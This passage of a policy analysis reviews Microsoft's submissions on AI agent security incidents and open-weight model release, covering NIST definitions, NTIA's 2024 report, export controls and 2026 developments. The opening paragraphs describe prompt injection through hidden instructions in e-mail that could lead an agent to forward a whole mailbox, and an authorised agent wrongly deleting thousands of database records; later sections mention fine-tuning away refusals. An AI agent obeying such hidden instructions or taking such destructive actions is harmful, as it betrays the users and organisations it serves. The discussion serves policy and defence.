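Microsoft had already named hidden instructions in 2024 as a risk for both of its summarisers. A summariser that follows an instruction hidden in an e-mail may produce a bad summary, while an agent that does so may forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that respondents regarded hidden instructions as the most important threat, and that two think tanks cited attacks that beat the models' defences more than 90% of the time. Several companies therefore wanted at least one fixed control outside the model, such as a rule that blocks certain actions regardless of the model's output. Testers can check that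 control only by testing the whole system, which strengthens the argument Microsoft made in 2024.

Microsoft's request about incidents concerned the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which governs security in federal agencies, and NIST's guide to responding to incidents. Microsoft and Anthropic both argued that their definitions don't fit an authorised AI agent that causes harm. The law's definition mainly covers threats to information or systems "without lawful authority", or violations of law or security policy. Suppose an agency lets an agent edit a database, and the agent misunderstands a request and deletes thousands of valid records. Nobody broke in and the agent had permission to make changes, so staff might not treat or report the loss as a security incident.

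NIST had already used a broader definition in its 2024 guide for generative AI. Under that definition, an event is an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributes, even indirectly, to certain harms, including harm to people's health, rights or property. It doesn't matter whether the system had permission. This would cover the deleted records if their loss caused one of those harms, but it could also cover more small mistakes than anyone would have time to investigate. A workable reporting rule would need a severity threshold.

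NIST can revise its own guide, but Congress would have to change the definition in the law. Riggs and colleagues, who summarised the docket for NIST, reported that respondents saw security concerns as a barrier to adopting agents. They also reported that respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

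## What did Microsoft say about releasing open-weight models?

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company that released them can't fix a bad release by changing the model or switching it off, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. In February 2024 the NTIA asked the public what the government should do about this and received 332 comments. In its comment, dated 27 March, Microsoft said developers should assess the risks before they release weights, and the government should rely mainly on voluntary standards, its own purchasing and laws against harmful uses. Microsoft made an exception for models that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

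### Availability and open source

Microsoft began by asking the NTIA not to use the word "open" on its own. People use it both for models they can download and for models whose licence lets them do what they like with them. Microsoft called the first property "availability", meaning who can get the model. Open source means the freedom to use, study, modify and share the model. That freedom depends on the licence and on which parts the developer releases. Retraining a model, for example, takes the original code and data as well as the weights.

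A model whose weights anyone can download isn't open source if its licence forbids commercial use and its training data is secret. A rule meant to stop dangerous models from spreading should still cover it, because a criminal will ignore the licence, but an exemption meant to reduce paperwork for open source volunteers needn't include it. To make this distinction, Microsoft relied on a draft definition from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, and disclosed that it sponsors the group.

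Microsoft's scale of availability has five steps:

1. Anyone can download the weights, data and code and use them for any purpose.
2. Anyone can download all three, but the licence restricts what they may do.
3. Anyone can download the weights.
4. People use the model through an application or a programming interface while the developer keeps the weights (hosted access).
5. Nobody outside the developer can use the model.

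The top two steps differ only in the licence, so Microsoft partly brought back the confusion it wanted to remove. The scale is also a poor guide to danger. An attacker with the weights probably gains little from the training data, while an outside researcher who wants to check the model may gain a lot. The biggest change in the developer's control comes between the third and fourth steps, as Microsoft's comparison of risks makes clear:

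| How people get the model | Risk for the developer | Risk for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, data and code | Loses its trade secrets and can't monitor or prevent misuse | Takes on responsibility for how they use it |
| Weights only | Has little technical protection for its intellectual property and can't monitor or prevent misuse | Takes on the same responsibility and can't retrain the model from scratch |
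| Hosted access | Shares responsibility with the user | Shares responsibility, depends on the provider and usually can't modify the model |
| Fully closed | Bears all the responsibility | The developer is the only user |

This comparison leaves out everyone else, such as a woman whose classmate makes fake nude pictures of her, or the patients of a hospital that hackers shut down. If nobody can find the user, these victims get little help from the user having "taken on responsibility".

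### One release, step by step

If a company wanted to publish the weights of a model that is good at finding security flaws in software, Microsoft would have it start with the specific attributes that create risk. Here, those are the model's skill at writing working attacks, the number of people who could get it, and how easily they could fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) to stop it refusing harmful requests.

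The company would then estimate the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, the internet or other tools. By Microsoft's reasoning, widely releasing a model that is no better than the free hacking tools that have been online for years would make little difference, while widely releasing one that can find unknown flaws in hospital software within minutes would make a large difference.

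Microsoft argued that protections inside a model are necessary but not sufficient, and that the applications built on it need their own, such as filters on inputs and outputs. That is good advice for a hospital or a bank that uses the model, but an attacker can build an application without filters. Microsoft also mentioned a technique for making a model "unlearn" harmful knowledge, and research on "self-destructing" models that are harder to retrain for harmful purposes. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the July report on the agency's inquiry, found that experts had only a limited understanding of how well different safeguards worked.

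Finally, the company could release the model in phases. It might offer hosted access to a few hundred security firms, then to the public, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. Microsoft recommended this because nobody can "take back" weights once they are published, so it is better to find problems while few people have access.

Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but it can mislead over a series of them. Suppose each of ten releases raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% compared with the release before. Each adds little, but after the tenth the chance is 63% higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). The NTIA's own test had this problem because it compared future models with those already released. The NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one, but it didn't explain how to keep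 the baseline from rising.

### What phased release can't do

Releasing a model in phases protects people only while the developer can still limit access. The developer has that control when it hosts the model, but much less when it gives the weights to a small group, since any member can copy the file and put it online. After that, taking the model down from one website achieves little. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

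A trial can also miss the most important danger, which is what the model might do once someone removes its safeguards. Customers use the hosted version with those safeguards in place. To test for that danger, the company has to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes itself, or pay someone else to try, before it publishes the weights. Phased release is useful for finding surprises in ordinary use, but it is a poor substitute for this test.

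### The exception for weapons

Microsoft treated weapons differently, arguing that some capabilities could do so much damage that the breadth of a model's distribution, which "primarily affects the probability of a risk", wouldn't change what the government needed to do. A competent agency, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear matters, would define these capabilities. A model with them, or the place where it runs, might need a licence, and export restrictions could also apply. This kept a small part of the licensing scheme Microsoft had proposed in 2023.

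But probability matters a lot for rare disasters. Suppose one user in ten million would try to build a weapon with the model. If 1,000 approved people have access, the chance that at least one of them would try is about 1 in 10,000. If ten million people download the weights, the expected number of such users is one.

Microsoft could reasonably answer that 1 in 10,000 is already too high when thousands might die, so the government should act in both cases. But the two cases call for different actions. A licence could require the operator of a hosted model to check its customers and watch for suspicious requests. Nobody can enforce such a condition on ten million copies, some of them on home computers, and an export restriction comes too late once the file is on a public website. The government would have to act before downloadable weights are released. Microsoft came close to accepting this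 elsewhere in its letter, writing that better tests might one day reveal an "urgent need" to limit the distribution of a model's weights.

### How a careful licence could bring a model under export control

US export rules don't apply to software that counts as "published". Microsoft read the rules to mean that a model counts as published only if it is freely available to the public with no limits on its distribution.

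Two companies could release equally capable models, one under the MIT License, which allows any use, and the other under an OpenRAIL licence, which forbids certain harmful uses. The second model might not count as published, so a future export control could cover it but not the first, leaving the more careful company with the greater legal burden. Microsoft asked the NTIA to agree on matching definitions with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

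The rules might not work this way. The definition concerns limits on distributing software, while OpenRAIL licences mainly limit how people use it. But these licences typically require anyone who shares the model to impose the same restrictions on the recipient, which an official could regard as a limit on distribution. The question briefly gained practical importance in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

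### The rules Microsoft preferred

Microsoft thought that directly regulating the development of open source models would be difficult and would probably hamper research. It preferred that the government ban harmful uses, such as making and sharing sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk uses would face the same regulation whether the model was open or closed, as under the European Union's AI Act. Standards and voluntary guidance would cover the rest.

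Microsoft also wanted federal agencies to set safety and security requirements for the AI systems they buy or build. A 2021 executive order had used federal purchasing in this way to spread NIST's guide to secure software development. A company that improves its model to win a government contract will often sell the improved version to other customers.

These measures work on businesses that want government customers and on people whom the police can identify. They do little about an anonymous group that fine-tunes a model for fraud, or a foreign developer that doesn't sell to the US government. Microsoft wanted developers to prepare for failures with processes like those for software flaws, where researchers report a problem and the maker issues a fix. But a developer can't force people to replace a model they have already downloaded with a safer version, and attackers have good reason to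 keep the old one.

### What GitHub and OpenAI told the same inquiry

Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub filed its own comment on the same day. GitHub (2024) opposed restrictions more firmly, arguing that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify them. It distinguished reckless use, such as relying on a biased model to make decisions, from malicious use, such as fraud or hacking. It saw no added risk of reckless use from downloadable weights, since closed models can be biased too, and thought that published code and documentation might even help people avoid mistakes. It accepted that downloadable weights add some risk of malicious use.

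Microsoft and GitHub made the same request about export rules but differed on licences. Microsoft supported releasing models under terms that improve safety and security. GitHub thought OpenRAIL-style terms had an admirable aim but were ambiguous, hard to enforce and could conflict with one another. It also argued that they don't deter malicious users. GitHub is probably right, because someone willing to commit fraud is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence. But it also has an interest in simple licences, because they make sharing easier and more than 100 million developers use its site to share software and models.

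GitHub was also reassured by the scarcity of machine-learning experts, which limited how many people could use a model maliciously. That was a fair point in 2024, but it is weaker now that AI agents can do much of the programming. GitHub's other main point, that restrictions in one country don't stop anyone from releasing a model in another, has become stronger.

OpenAI's comment emphasized the risks more than Microsoft's letter did. The two companies had recently cut off several state-backed hacking groups that were misusing OpenAI's models. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. This example illustrates the value of hosted access better than anything in Microsoft's letter. It shows that a developer who publishes weights gives up the ability to cut off users, though it isn't a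 decisive argument against open weights, since the groups could also switch to another model.

### What the NTIA decided

The NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. Possible actions ranged from controls on dangerous materials to mandatory licences before release or a ban on publishing certain weights.

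An appendix illustrates how this could work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to build a weapon with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with supplies that anyone may legally order, the government should consider restricting either the models or the supplies. If the law already controlled the supplies tightly, the government might not need to act. The NTIA offered this only as a template, but it is more practical than Microsoft's account of when to intervene, because it considers what an attacker needs besides the model.

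Most of the NTIA's report fits what Microsoft wanted. It assessed open models by their marginal risk, asked for more expertise in government and left developers free to publish. Export controls were an exception. Microsoft had accepted export restrictions on models with weapons-related capabilities, but didn't want other open models to be covered unintentionally. The report mentioned export law as one possible basis for restrictions and didn't limit them to models with those capabilities. The agreement on marginal risk is weak evidence that Microsoft influenced the NTIA, which reported that commenters generally favoured that approach.

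The NTIA's plan depended on the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a new capability appearing in the best closed models and appearing in an open-weight one. Officials could use that time to study the closed model and decide whether to act. The agency admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

### Open weights in 2025 and 2026

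The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favourable to open models. It let developers choose between open and closed releases but promised a supportive environment for open ones, which it considered valuable to start-ups, researchers and American influence abroad. It asked the NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt them. The plan also directed NIST's CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, so some of the monitoring the NTIA had wanted continued.

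Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). The NTIA's inquiry took about five months from the request for comments to the report. A government that started a similar study when a dangerous capability first appeared might not finish before people could download an open-weight model with that capability.

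Hedlin also points out that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. A US ban on publishing weights wouldn't bind the Chinese companies. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't cede the field to China. That could give law-abiding users a better choice, but anyone who prefers weaker safeguards could still use the Chinese models.

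Microsoft published an open letter to US policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July 2026. The 25 companies that first signed it did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI soon joined, and Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, saw the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open-weight models. He thought the worry was reasonable after the government's recent treatment of Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5. Earlier in July, after abrupt export-control moves against Anthropic and OpenAI, Brad Smith had complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*).

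The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of released weights and can hardly trace modified versions. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they still opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many teams can find and fix flaws in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The argument about defence is strong where a defender can act quickly. A bank, for example, can scan its own software with the same model that criminals use and repair what it finds. But a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff may be attacked long before its systems are repaired.

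The letter also addressed a dispute about how Chinese developers had caught up. *Microsoft défend l'IA open-weight au moment où Washington envisage de nouvelles restrictions* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering its response to accusations that Chinese laboratories had plundered American technology. The dispute centred on distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Xinhua reports that the signatories called distillation a widely used technique and wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying. It is fair to distinguish the two, since a company may distil its own large model into a cheaper one. But the distinction leaves open how anyone would prove that a foreign developer had copied unlawfully, and what could be done about weights that were already public.

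Microsoft has its own reasons to defend open weights. It can earn money by running other companies' models on its cloud, and it has published weights itself, including some versions of its small Phi models. Its more recent MAI models were proprietary. At the end of July 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, said the company was considering open-weight releases of some of them, according to 杨's *AI战略或将转向，报道：中国AI崛起下，微软考虑支持“开放权重”AI模型*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Suleyman wanted Microsoft to depend less on OpenAI and described its approach as pragmatic. He also called for the industry to agree on safeguards before it deploys more capable models. On 17 November the company released seven more MAI models, which Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) promoted mainly for their low price.
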